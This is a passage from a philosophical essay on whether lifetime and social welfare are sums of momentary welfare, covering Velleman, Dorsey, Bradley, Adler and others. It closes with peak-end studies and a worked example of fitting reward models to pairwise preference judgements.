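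Dorsey's pleasure machine example is harder to dismiss. Two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate bare pleasure. One gets a little more pleasure each year and the other a little less, but their lifetime totals are the same. It is hard to believe that the first has the better life. Dorsey also compares Jack McKeon, who won the World Series as a manager in his seventies, with John Riggins, an American football star who peaked at 33. Both succeeded at what they set out to do, and each peaked at a time that suited his project. Even if McKeon's life sloped upward to his late success and Riggins's sloped downward after his early one, the slopes seem to give no reason to prefer either life.

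Dorsey keeps the explanation that a rise is usually a sign of something else, above all successful long-term projects. So he accepts premise 2 as a claim about how events are connected, but not as a claim about slope. For the futures in the earlier table, his view would favour Earned Rise over Lucky Rise, but it gives no reason to rank Lucky Rise above Falling unless Falling contains failed projects that Lucky Rise does not.

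### Putting the story into the moments

Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, describes atomism as the claim that we can understand something wholly through its parts and their intrinsic properties. Holism is the claim that we also need the relations among the parts, or properties that belong only to the whole. Velleman is a holist about lifetime welfare. Someone who wants to keep adding up welfare but accepts that a life's story matters can answer him by letting the story affect the score for each moment, which means rejecting premise 1.

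Dorsey illustrates how adding up momentary welfare could account for the connections between events in a life. Suppose someone wanders into the ceremony for the Heisman Trophy, a prize for the best college football player, and wins it by a fluke. The moment is surely worth less to that person than to a player who has trained for years. If so, momentary welfare already depends on how the moment is related to others. Two lives with differently connected events will then have different totals, and adding may rank them correctly. Dorsey doesn't claim that lifetime welfare is a sum, only that our reactions to lives that improve over time can't refute that view.

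Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, go further and defend adding up momentary welfare. They divide it into three parts: how the person fares now, apart from past and future; what the past adds to the present, such as the years of research behind a Nobel Prize; and what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, from the future. The person needn't feel any of this, so a prizewinner too stunned to enjoy the ceremony still benefits from what led up to it.

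Hersch and Weltman, unlike Dorsey, don't let the actual future affect a moment's score. They hold that an athlete's painful training is good for her at the time if she can expect it to help her win, even if she later loses. They compare this with investment, where it would be unreasonable to sack a banker whose sound choices failed through bad luck.

To compare the approaches in the marriage case, suppose welfare is 3 a year during the unhappy decade and 7 a year for the next thirty years, and the success of the early effort makes the life better by 30. The 30 is only illustrative, since Velleman doubts that we can measure such value in units of momentary welfare.

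| | Each unhappy year | Each later year | Added for the whole life | Lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decade written off | 3 | 7 | 0 | 240 |
| Decade redeemed, Velleman | 3 | 7 | 30 | 270 |
| Decade redeemed, Dorsey | 6 | 7 | 0 | 270 |
| Decade redeemed, Hersch and Weltman | 3 | 8 | 0 | 270 |

All three approaches rank the redeemed life higher by the same amount. Dorsey grants that assigning the story's value to individual moments leaves the ranking of lives unchanged. The yearly scores now add up to lifetime welfare, but nobody can tell that an unhappy year should score a 6 without knowing how the marriage turned out. The telescoping identity lets a designer divide any overall score among the steps if each step's number may depend on the others, so the fact that the scores add up is no evidence that welfare accumulates.

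Separability over times isn't restored either, because replacing the happy ending with a divorce changes the scores of the first ten years even though the events of those years stay the same. So "relabelling" seems the right word for Dorsey's version.

Hersch and Weltman's version differs slightly because an evaluator can work out each score as the life goes along. The score is in effect a history-dependent reward. They resist this description and say that a score depends only on present facts, including the fact that the person has worked hard in the past. In one example, an actor called Val struggles in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and then wins an Academy Award. They say what matters is that Val can now view the award in light of those years, and that anything else that made the comparison possible would do as well. This is hard to accept. If the struggle must really have happened, the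 score for 2005 depends on earlier years. Otherwise, a false past that supported the same comparison would be worth as much to Val as a real one.

Hersch and Weltman's view does give different verdicts in some cases, including one they take from Dorsey's *Prudence and past selves* (2018). A physicist called Albert dies a year before finishing his life's work, and his student Joan completes it for his sake. Dorsey thinks that Joan's work makes Albert's life better. Hersch and Weltman count only how far Albert could have expected it, so if a freak accident had stopped Joan, his life would have been no worse. They admit that this goes against a common intuition. They suggest that part of the intuition is about the value of the physics or of Joan's loyalty, neither of which is value for Albert.

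Defenders of adding up welfare can answer almost any counterexample if they let the rest of a life affect how much welfare each part contains. The philosopher Owen King describes an artist whose work on poverty draws on years of being poor, and compares her with a version of herself who researched poverty while her parents supported her. King thinks the first life is better even though it contains less welfare. Hersch and Weltman answer that it contains more, because the hard years make her later achievements more valuable to her. If this reply is always available, the premise that lives can have equal totals and different stories is false by definition wherever the story matters. An official who scored each year's welfare without looking at the rest of a person's life would still find such lives.

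### Goods longer than a moment

*A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* (Bradley 2021) treats goods and bads as basic, rather than moments or whole lives. Examples are episodes of pleasure and pain or, on some theories, pieces of knowledge and acts of virtue. The value of a time comes from the basic goods and bads that occur at that time, and the value of a life comes from all those in it. To accommodate the rising life, Bradley allows a basic good to be a state that lasts for many years.

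Struggling for ten years and then succeeding could be a single basic good. Lifetime welfare would then be a sum over goods without being a sum over moments, much as constancy belonged to a sequence and not to any single time in it. Bradley can therefore accept all of Velleman's premises, including that lifetime welfare is not the sum of momentary welfare, and deny only that this makes whole lives the fundamental bearers of value. But he would then lose an advantage he claims for his view, that with small basic goods we needn't know what makes someone the same person over time. We do need to know this if a good consists in one person's struggling and later succeeding.

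Bramble rejects premise 1 in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*. Bramble had argued earlier that only lifetime welfare matters in itself, and the book adds that momentary welfare doesn't exist. One of the book's arguments is that if momentary welfare mattered on top of lifetime welfare, the total would be absurdly large. A life of eighty years contains about 2.5 billion seconds, and the sum would have to include the welfare of every second, every pair of seconds and every longer period.

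Bradley replies that this counts the same goods repeatedly. If two people each have 10 units of happiness, their combined happiness is worth 20. Adding that 20 to the two tens to get 40 would count the same happiness twice. Similarly, a pleasant second can matter for what it adds to a life without counting again when we assess the life.

Bramble also argues against redemption. If later success completely cancels what a misfortune took away from someone's life, the person should neither dread the misfortune beforehand nor regret it afterwards, so it's unclear in what sense it was ever bad for them. Velleman would answer that people live through each moment as well as through a whole life, and that neither point of view overrides the other. The marriage example seems to support him, because someone facing ten unhappy years would have reason to dread them even if the happy ending were guaranteed.

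If Bramble is right, the argument from rising lives fails, but so does adding up welfare over time, since there are no momentary amounts to add. Bradley points out that we can still ask whether it is better for the things that make a life good to come early or late.

### Three kinds of coherence

People who care about a life's story often praise its coherence, which can mean different things. One is carrying projects through. Dorsey's example is the project of becoming a world-class tennis player, which connects taking up the game, practising, entering tournaments and winning. Another is having values that develop for reasons the person accepts. A soldier's turn to pacifism is coherent in this sense if it comes from long reflection on what he has seen, but not if it comes from hypnosis. A third is that someone could tell the life as a single story.

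A person can carry out a long project, hold her values for reasons she accepts, or have a life that makes a good story, without doing all three. A pianist might reach the concert hall after thirty years of practice although her parents drilled the ambition into her and she has never found a reason for it. Her project succeeds, but she doesn't hold her values for reasons she accepts. A priest who slowly argues himself out of his faith has such reasons but gives up his project. Someone who moves from country to country because of war, a shipwreck and a lottery win may have neither the project nor the reasons, and still be an excellent subject for a novel.

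Velleman's marriage case favours carrying a project through, but that is only one way to make use of a bad decade. A person might leave the first marriage after thinking hard about what they owe their partner and themselves, and Velleman accepts that a failed marriage is not a complete loss if its lessons help the next one succeed.

Being tellable as a story is the weakest of the three, because almost anything can be told as one. Dorsey concedes that even his hungover weekends contain narrative relations of some sort. To decide which narratives are valuable, he would consult our judgements about which lives are good. That protects his view from counterexamples, but then we can't use the idea of a good story as an independent way to identify good lives. Connie Rosati, whom Hersch and Weltman count as an ally, thinks that narrative relations have no value of their own. On her view, telling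 ourselves stories helps us by improving how we are doing now and what we do next. If those are the only benefits, later welfare scores already include them.

Different kinds of coherence also require an evaluator to know different things. To credit finished projects, an evaluator might only need a list of those under way. Changes in values are harder to track. The reflective soldier and the hypnotised one may behave identically afterwards, so the evaluator would have to know why they changed their minds.

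### From a person to a civilisation

In the marriage case, the same person suffers and later finds the suffering worthwhile. In Earned Rise, many of those who dug the canals in the first decade may be dead by the fourth, and would not benefit from their descendants' gratitude.

Velleman's own account makes it hard to extend his claims about a single life to a civilisation. He argues that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that is incapable of caring about it. He assumes a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about one sequence of moments more than another. Its good moments are good for it when they happen, but they don't add up to anything, "not even to zero". A civilisation, too, cares about its own course only in the sense that its members do.

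This counts against the sum as much as against the story. If a civilisation is like the cow, its decades have no total value for it, whether or not we adjust for how they are connected. Someone who adds up welfare over centuries must think the total is good for some reason other than being good for the civilisation, and someone who values the story can say the same about the story.

Part of the story's value may belong to individuals. If Dorsey is right about Albert, a digger's life also goes better if her canal feeds people after her death. Earned Rise would then be better than Lucky Rise for particular people, and nobody would have to treat civilisation as a subject. Hersch and Weltman, however, would credit the digger only with what she could have expected. The idea of values developing by accepted reasons is harder to apply to a civilisation. Citizens can persuade one another to abolish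 a cruel punishment, but no single mind accepts the reasons, and a majority may accept them while silencing everyone who disagrees, so somebody would have to decide whose acceptance counts.

It's also unclear where one civilisation ends and another begins. Bradley discusses a hypothetical person who splits into two, with 10 units of pleasure before the split and 10 in each branch afterwards. If whole lives are fundamental and each branch shares the earlier part, there are two lives worth 20 each, or 40 in all. Counting each pleasure once gives 30, which he finds more plausible. Civilisations can branch in a similar way when settlers found new states. If each state's history counts as a whole and includes the centuries they share, those centuries count twice.

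In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore defended the principle of organic unities, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His best-known example is the awareness of something beautiful. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little value, as does awareness by itself, but that awareness of the beautiful object is very valuable. Moore meant that the whole is good, not that it is good for someone, so his principle offers a way to value a whole that has no subject. Velleman notes that the value of a life, as he understands it, is an organic whole in Moore's sense.

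Velleman also describes a social case that fits the principle. Some people think that a fairer distribution makes a society better even if total welfare stays the same. They may care only about the proportions, which follow from the amounts alone, or they may care whether people deserve their shares, which depends on what they did. Similarly, a believer in organic unities could value the rise in welfare over a sequence of decades for itself, or could value the fact that the canals produced the harvests.

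For Moore, a part has the same value in every whole, so the scores in Earned Rise stay at 2, 4, 6 and 8 and any extra value belongs to the sequence. That rules out Dorsey's method of assigning the extra value to the individual moments. But Moore's principle doesn't specify which sequences have extra value, or how much. An admirer of tragedy could use it to rank Falling first. It can also favour futures in which people fare worse. If an earned rise is worth 2 extra points, a rise through 2, 4, 6 and 7 totals 21 and ranks above a steady 5 across four steps, which totals 20. Yet the rise contains only 19 points of welfare, and the extra 2 points need not be good for anyone.

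## Adding across people as well as times

Each score in Earned Rise already combines the welfare of everyone alive in the society that decade. As with Broome's snapshots, an evaluator can't tell from the scores whether the same people do well in every decade.

### Ann and Ben

Suppose that only two people exist and both live through the same two periods.

| World | Ann | Ben | Lifetime totals |
|---|---|---|---|
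| X | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 10 and 10 |
| Y | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | 16 and 4 |

In X Ann and Ben take turns being well off, and in Y Ann is always ahead. In every period of both worlds, one person's welfare is 8 and the other's is 2, so a score that adds up the welfare in a period is always 10. A score that penalises inequality by subtracting half the gap between Ann and Ben is also constant, at 7 in all four periods. Any score that depends on which levels occur but not on who has them will likewise be the same in every period of both worlds. The two worlds then have identical sequences of scores, so even a rule that rewards rising or steady scores must rank them equally.

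The levels already include Ben's resentment in Y and any dread Ann feels in X. Many people would still think Y worse, because one person has all the bad periods. Someone who cares only about total welfare can reply that both worlds contain 20 units and are equally good.

### Two orders of aggregation

An evaluator can combine the four levels in a world in two orders. The people-first order combines Ann's and Ben's levels within each period, then adds up the periods. The times-first order adds up each person's life, then combines the lives. The order makes no difference with a plain sum, but it can matter if any step is non-linear.

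Prioritarianism, for example, is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Square roots, which served earlier to express risk aversion, are one way to express this. If w is the welfare of person i in period t, the two orders give

$$\text{people first: } \sum_t \sum_i \sqrt{w_{i,t}} \qquad \text{times first: } \sum_i \sqrt{\sum_t w_{i,t}}$$

The table adds a world Z in which both people are at 5 throughout.

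| World | Plain sum | People first | Times first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 8, 2 and 2, 8 | 20 | 8.49 | 6.32 |
| Y: 8, 8 and 2, 2 | 20 | 8.49 | 6.00 |
| Z: 5, 5 and 5, 5 | 20 | 8.94 | 6.32 |

Adding across people first ranks Z highest and X and Y equally. Adding across times first ranks X and Z equally and Y lowest. The people-first rule can even rank one world above another in which everyone has a better life. If Ann and Ben were both at 4.6 throughout, each life would total 9.2, compared with 10 in X, but the people-first value would be 8.58, compared with 8.49 in X.

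Economists who measure poverty face the same choice. Hoy and Zheng (2008), in *Measuring Lifetime Poverty*, consider requiring path independence, which makes the two orders give consistent results for a society. They also let a person's lifetime poverty depend on both their poverty in each period and their poverty over their whole life. With a poverty line of 5, half the population is poor in every period of both X and Y. Over a whole life, nobody in X averages below the line, but Ben in Y does. Whether X has less poverty depends on whether a period out of poverty can make up for a period in it, a question Calvo and Dercon (2007) raise.

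Under uncertainty, averaging over possible outcomes is a third operation, and its place in the order matters too. Suppose a fair coin decides in each of two periods whether Ann or Ben gets 8, with the other getting 2, and the evaluator cares only about the worse-off life. Each person has an expected lifetime total of 10, so averaging over outcomes first gives 10. But half the time the same person wins both tosses and the other's total is only 4, while the rest of the time both total 10. Taking the worse-off total in each outcome first, then averaging, therefore gives 7.

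Hall and colleagues simulated this difference with 13 buses shared between a city and a suburb for a week. Rules that averaged over possible outcomes before comparing the two areas came close to equality in a typical week, but left a large gap when demand in the city was high every day. A rule that tracked what each area had actually received and compensated the one that was behind greatly reduced the gap in both cases.

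### The case for whole lives

Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), a book on how governments should value reductions in the risk of death, defends combining welfare across the times in each person's life before combining it across people. Under *lifetime welfarism*, how good a world is depends only on how good each person's whole life is for that person. Under *time-slice welfarism*, it depends instead on how people fare at moments or during stages of their lives.

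Adler argues that welfare at a moment is often indeterminate if it depends only on what is true at that moment. Suppose that, at a given moment, Ahmed is adopting a goal in one world and working towards a different goal in another. Whether he is doing better at that moment in the first world or the second depends on which goal he will achieve, and facts about the moment don't settle that.

A short proof shows why no way of scoring moments solves the problem. Suppose a project has three steps (adopting a goal, working on it and achieving it) and adds nothing to a life unless it is completed. Suppose also that a life is better whenever one moment in it scores higher and the rest stay the same. Adopting a goal and then doing nothing leaves the life no better, so adopting must score the same as idleness. By the same reasoning, so must working and achieving. But then a completed project scores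 the same as three idle steps, although it makes the life better.

Leaving such goods out of the momentary scores would ignore part of what makes lives go well. Dorsey avoids this by letting later events change the scores. Adler objects that if some other times count, there is no reason to exclude the rest, so comparing two moments would turn into comparing two lives. He acknowledges that none of this is a problem for someone who thinks that welfare consists of pleasure and pain from moment to moment.

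His other argument applies even when every moment has a definite score. It relies on the *separateness of persons*, the idea that moving welfare within one life is different from taking it from one person to give to another. Suppose Ann, now at 8, could give up 1 unit to raise either herself in a later period or Ben from 2 to 4. The people-first prioritarian has to value both changes equally, because the same levels change by the same amounts. She also has to ignore how the rest of each life goes, so she would approve of the transfer to Ben just as strongly if Ann's other years were miserable and his were wonderful.

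The plain sum also treats the two changes alike, counting each as a gain of 1. John Rawls made the separateness of persons famous as an objection to utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by total welfare. A utilitarian who doesn't accept this objection has no reason to prefer one order to the other, at least when the same people live for the same length of time.

Adler limits his defence to beings with a sense of their own past and future. He imagines a farmer with two cows and only enough food for one this week. One of the cows has gone hungry before. He thinks fairness gives the farmer no reason to feed that cow rather than the other, because a cow can't regard past meals as compensation for present hunger. If he is right, an evaluator could add up the welfare of some animals moment by moment without tracking which animal each moment belonged to.

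Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, goes further, holding that nothing is good or bad unless it makes someone's life as a whole better or worse in some way. He argues partly from death, which doesn't seem to make people worse off while they are alive or after they have died. Bradley answers that the dead have a welfare level of zero. Bramble replies with the case of Rip, who has a very happy childhood and adulthood separated by a long period of unconsciousness. If Rip were at zero throughout that period, his average welfare would be very low, which seems wrong. Bramble concludes that Rip has no welfare level while unconscious, and neither do the dead, so death can harm a life without making any time in it worse. This is no reason to stop adding up moments, because a sum is also lower when good years are missing.

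His argument from headaches is a more direct challenge. If a mild headache lowers welfare by 0.001 units and an early death lowers it by 300, then 300,000 mild headaches, each in a different person, are as bad as the death, and one more makes them worse. Most people reject this. Bramble says that an extra mild headache makes someone worse off at the time but doesn't make their life any worse, so it isn't bad at all. He allows that many headaches in one life can make it worse. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the headaches are spread among people, as well as how many occur in each period, to say how bad they are.

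But if a thousand headaches make a life worse, at some point one more headache must make a difference. In a population of 300,000, some people are probably already at that point, so giving everyone one more headache would make some lives worse. Bramble's view reduces the weight of small harms spread over many people, but it doesn't clearly reduce it to zero.

### Present suffering and present inequality

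The philosopher Dennis McKerlie questioned whether whole lives are all that matters. *Health(care) and the temporal subject* credits him with raising a neglected issue in theories of justice, which is that a theory has to specify the period over which it compares people, as well as what they should share and in what pattern.

McKerlie, in *Equality and Time*, describes a "simultaneous segments view", which adds up the inequality that exists at each time. The gap between Ann and Ben is 6 in every period, so X and Y both contain 12 units of inequality. On this view, the tie between them is correct. An arrangement with Ann as master and Ben as servant may seem unjust while it lasts, even if they will later swap roles. A critic can reply that the apparent injustice lies in one person's power over the other, not in the difference in welfare.

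The choice affects what to do halfway through. Suppose Ann had 8 units in the first period and Ben had 2, and there are 10 to share in the second. Someone who wants equal lifetime totals would give Ann 2 and Ben 8. Someone who holds the simultaneous segments view wouldn't compensate for past inequality and would give them 5 each, which leaves their lifetime totals at 13 and 7.

Galanis and Veneziani, in *Equality of when?*, also discuss equality between corresponding segments of lives, such as Ann's youth and Ben's youth, which may fall in different decades. *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) proposes matching people's best periods with each other and their worst periods with each other. By this measure, there is no inequality in X, because both people have a best period of 8 and a worst of 2. But if Ann had 5 and 5 while Ben had 2 and 8, there would be inequality despite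 their equal totals.

McKerlie's case for applying moral concern to particular times is stronger when it concerns suffering instead of gaps between people. McKerlie (2001) argues in *Dimensions of Equality* that this approach is easier to defend for priority than for equality. Adler reports two of his examples. In one, relieving a person's intense pain seems more important than reducing milder pain by a larger amount at another time in the same life. In the other, immigrants who once endured terrible poverty now own shops in a neighbourhood whose residents are poorer than they are. The immigrants may have had worse lives overall, but the residents seem to have the stronger claim to help with poverty.

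Adler replies that a lifetime view can often reach the same verdicts, because resources and relief do more for people who have little. In his example, welfare in a period is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of two goods. Kim has 9 and 144, and Leia has 25 and 100, so each has a welfare of 15. Giving Kim 10 more of the first good raises her welfare by 1.36, while giving Leia 15 more raises hers by only 1.32. The lifetime view therefore favours the smaller gift to Kim. This explains why help should often go to people who are badly off now, but it doesn't cover a choice between equal gains in welfare. Someone who would give a unit of welfare to the person suffering now, even if another person has had a worse life, disagrees with Adler about whether lifetime welfare should decide who has priority.

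Parfit's work on personal identity gives such a person some support. An old man may have only weak psychological connections to his happy childhood, so it is unclear how much that childhood makes up for his present misery. Adler answers that the man can still recognise those years as his own, and that a theory could count a life that lacks psychological unity as worse.

### When the people change

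Two periods are enough to illustrate Broome's comparison between longer and shorter lives. Suppose that in the first case, Ann lives through both periods with a welfare of 8 in each. In the second, Ann has a welfare of 8 in the first period and then dies, and Cara is born and has a welfare of 8 in the second period. Total welfare in each period is 8 in both cases, but the first case contains one life with a total of 16 and the second contains two lives with 8 each.

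Looking at whole lives distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't automatically favour the longer life. The times-first prioritarian value is √16 = 4 for Ann alone and √8 + √8 = 5.66 for Ann and Cara, so replacement ranks higher. To reverse this ranking, the evaluator must subtract more than about 1.66 for each life, which is the square root of a lifetime total of about 2.75. Adler considers such critical-level views but doesn't choose between them and views that use the level at which a life is as good as not existing.

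Even for a utilitarian, the two orders can give different results depending on where the subtraction occurs. If the evaluator subtracts 3 for each person in each period, an extra period of life at welfare level 2 lowers the value of the world by 1, even though it adds 2 to that person's lifetime total.

Ord's framework excludes the average over everyone who will ever live, and the same case shows why a score for each period can't capture it. Average welfare is 8 in both periods whether or not Cara replaces Ann, but the average life is worth 16 if she doesn't and 8 if she does.

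Adler adds to the objection about ancient Egypt. On an average view, planners need to know how well past generations lived only if a policy might change the number of births, even though no policy can affect the dead. He considers this a good reason to prefer total or critical-level views.

### What a record has to keep

The views differ in how much an evaluator needs to know about the past.

| View | What the record must contain |
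|---|---|
| Total welfare | One total per period |
| Priority or equality at each time | Everyone's level in that period, without names |
| Priority or equality between lives | Who each person is, and a running lifetime total for each |
| Average over all lives | Total welfare and the number of people who have ever lived |
| Best periods matched with best, worst with worst | Each person's full list of levels |

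The evaluator needs only a code to identify each person, and the code must stay the same from one period to the next. When someone dies, a lifetime prioritarian evaluator can add the square root of that person's final welfare total to a general sum and then delete the code.

Many statistics lack this link between periods. A survey that questions a new sample every year would give the same results in X and Y. *Empirical Issues in Lifetime Poverty Measurement* (Hoy, Thompson and Zheng, 2010) contrasts such cross-sectional measures with ones based on people's experience over their lives. The journal version compares several lifetime measures using a US panel data set, which follows the same people over time.

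A planner also needs the record so that it can keep promises of later compensation. Hall and colleagues describe an energy controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then makes a new plan. One plan gives a household no grid energy at first and more later. If the controller keeps replanning in the same way, the household may never get any.

The same could happen to Ben. A planner who looks two periods ahead might choose X, giving Ann 8 and Ben 2 now and promising Ben 8 next. If the planner then forgets the first period and makes the same plan again, Ann gets another 8 and Ben another 2, which is world Y. A planner who kept running totals, 8 for Ann and 2 for Ben, could see that it was Ben's turn.

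## How people judge sequences, and reward models learned from those judgements

A record of Ann's and Ben's welfare is only as good as its scores, which somebody has to supply. People can report how they feel during an experience or judge the whole of it afterwards. Their overall judgements often differ from the sum of their moment-by-moment reports, in a fairly predictable way. This matters for reward models because engineers usually fit them to judgements of stretches of behaviour and assume that those judgements follow a sum over the steps.

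### Axioms for adding up moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, make a formal case for adding up welfare over time. They call the pleasure or pain of a moment *instant utility*, and a person's later verdict on an episode *remembered utility*. Both can differ from the weight the person gives the episode when making choices. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters, even though one of them hurts him.

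They want to rank episodes by *total utility*, using only the curve of instant utility. They propose three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at some moment never lowers total utility.
3. If one stretch has higher total utility than another, putting it in the other's place within a longer episode raises the total utility of the longer episode.

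Their theorem is that these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by the area under a transformed curve:

$$U = \int v(u(t))\,dt$$

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 to the neutral state.

The third axiom resembles Debreu's independence condition but is stricter, because a stretch has to keep its rank wherever it occurs. Multiplying each score by its step number and adding the results satisfies Debreu's condition but not this axiom. Under that rule, (1, 5) totals 11 and (4, 3) totals 10, but after two earlier steps they contribute 23 and 24, so their ranking reverses.

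It follows that order makes no difference and only the time spent at each level counts. The rough argument is by contradiction. Suppose a rise from 2 to 8 were better than a fall from 8 to 2. A hundred rises in a row would then be better than a hundred falls, and the advantage should grow with every pair. But moving the first 2 to the end turns the hundred rises into the hundred falls. The two episodes therefore differ only in the position of one step at 2, which can make only a limited difference. The advantage can't keep growing, so the rise can't be better.

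The theorem requires only the order of instant utilities and a neutral point, because duration supplies the unit of measurement. If three minutes of a mild pleasure exactly make up for one minute of a pain, the pain is three times as far from neutral as the pleasure. Someone still has to judge, considering all four minutes together, that the pleasure exactly makes up for the pain. If differences in instant utility already have a meaning, the third axiom can be replaced by a condition about adding the same constant to both curves for the same length of time, and the transformation v is no longer needed.

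Like Broome, Kahneman and colleagues reject separability for activities. They defend it only for instant utility, which must already include any effect of one activity on how much people enjoy the next. *Back to Kahneman*, a later commentary, calls this requirement comprehensiveness, adds that an episode must be independent of others it might be combined with, and argues that episodes meeting both requirements may be hard to find. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also sees philosophical problems with the separability and time-neutrality axioms. Anyone who shares Velleman's view of the redeemed marriage would reject the third axiom outright.

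Kahneman and colleagues also limit the theory to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant criterion. They assume that the scale's calibration stays the same throughout, but doubt that this would hold between a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Scores reported by different people in different centuries would be even harder to put on one scale.

### What people remember of an episode

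Adding up welfare step by step implies that extra pain at the end of a painful episode makes the episode worse, which seems hard to deny. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat this rule as a logical principle. They also illustrate the appeal of adding with a course of painful daily injections. Someone who thinks nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections is already adding up pain.

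People nevertheless break the rule. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C. Most found the extra half-minute less painful, though still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. This included 17 of the 21 whose reported discomfort had clearly fallen during the extra half-minute, and 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

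The usual explanation is the *peak-end rule*, according to which people judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and its duration hardly matters. In an earlier study, people looked at discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds more discomfort. The longer series has a higher sum (19 versus 15) but a lower peak-end average (6 versus 8). Across many such series, the worst and final ratings explained 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, and duration explained only another 3 per cent.

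Fredrickson and Kahneman found the same pattern with pleasant and unpleasant films that lasted about 45 seconds or about two minutes. The peak-end average correlated at 0.77 with later ratings of the pleasant films and 0.69 with those of the unpleasant ones. Once they controlled for that average, the correlations between duration and the ratings were 0.06 and −0.02, respectively.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried to apply the rule in a hospital. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 with the extension and 2.5 without it. Patients who had the extension later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others. About 53 per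 cent of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Chance could easily explain that gap, which became statistically significant only after adjustment for medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

This trial is weaker evidence against the sum than the cold-water experiment. The extended procedures were only about a minute longer on average, and their average pain was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 point-minutes with the extension and 99 without it, so the patients who remembered less pain had probably not endured noticeably more pain in total. Average pain also predicted later ratings better than peak pain or final pain alone.

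Other research gives the peak-end rule qualified support. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later judgements, and essentially no effect of duration. But the plain average predicted those judgements about as well as the peak-end score. Mah and Bernstein (2019) tried to replicate the rule with children and adults, and found little evidence for it in small, simple positive experiences.

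Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, followed 1,889 people in everyday life for four weeks, asking them several times a day how happy they felt. Afterwards everyone rated their happiness in general, and some also answered one of two more specific questions. The table shows how strongly each answer depended on a person's average, best and last reports in a statistical model that included all three.

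| Question | Average | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| How happy were you over the past four weeks? | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| What was your average answer? | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

When people tried to recall their average answer, the best and last moments had no detectable effect of their own. The best week still had an effect, so asking for an average reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

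### Mistakes about wholes, or value that a sum misses

A planner could treat these verdicts as mistakes and use the sum to correct them, or treat them as evidence that a whole sequence has value that its individual moments don't, and adjust the sum accordingly.

The cold-water choices look like mistakes. The students tended to say, wrongly, that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest moment. Most could tell which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge, and one, after comparing the durations, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. The experimenters doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. In other studies, people who chose between a longer and a shorter series of discomfort ratings almost always avoided the extra pain, though most had followed the peak-end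 rule when they judged such series one at a time. If the ending made up for the extra pain, we would expect people to still prefer the longer series when they saw both options clearly.

These experiments don't show that Velleman was wrong about the marriage. The episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain. Nothing that happened in the first minute gave meaning to the last. Someone can believe that an unhappy decade can lay the foundation for a happy one without believing that half a minute of milder pain redeems the minute before it.

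The peak-end rule casts doubt on one of the preferences about the five futures. Earned Rise and Lucky Rise both have a peak of 8 and an end of 8, so their peak-end average is 8. Falling has the same peak but ends at 2, so its average is 5. A person could therefore prefer a rise to a fall out of the same habit that led the students to choose more pain. But the habit can't explain a preference for Open over Closed, or for Earned Rise over Lucky Rise, whose scores are identical. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against pattern features than against history or option features.

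Memories can also count in a sum of welfare, because they affect people's later welfare. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) discusses whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. A doctor who adds up welfare could still say yes, because the sum includes years of less unpleasant memories, as well as the benefits of an early cancer diagnosis if the patient is more willing to return. The doctor would have to show that these gains exceed the extra pain, and the colonoscopy trial leaves the effect on return visits uncertain.

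### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Under the usual formula for reward models, the chance that a rater prefers one of two short clips depends only on the gap between their summed rewards. With a gap of 1, the clip with the higher sum has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95 per cent chance.

Suppose each step in the water system is normal service, a repair or a burst pipe. A rater prefers a clip with two normal steps and a repair to a clip with one normal step and two bursts. All rewards start at 0, so the model initially gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A simple training rule changes the reward for each kind of step by the prediction error, here 0.5, times its count in the preferred clip minus its count in the other.

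| Kind of step | Preferred clip | Rejected clip | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repair | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Burst pipe | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The sums are now 1.5 and −1.5, and the predicted probability rises to 95 per cent. But the rater may have cared only about the bursts, not the repair. One comparison can't show which steps mattered, so engineers need many comparisons in which the steps occur in different combinations.

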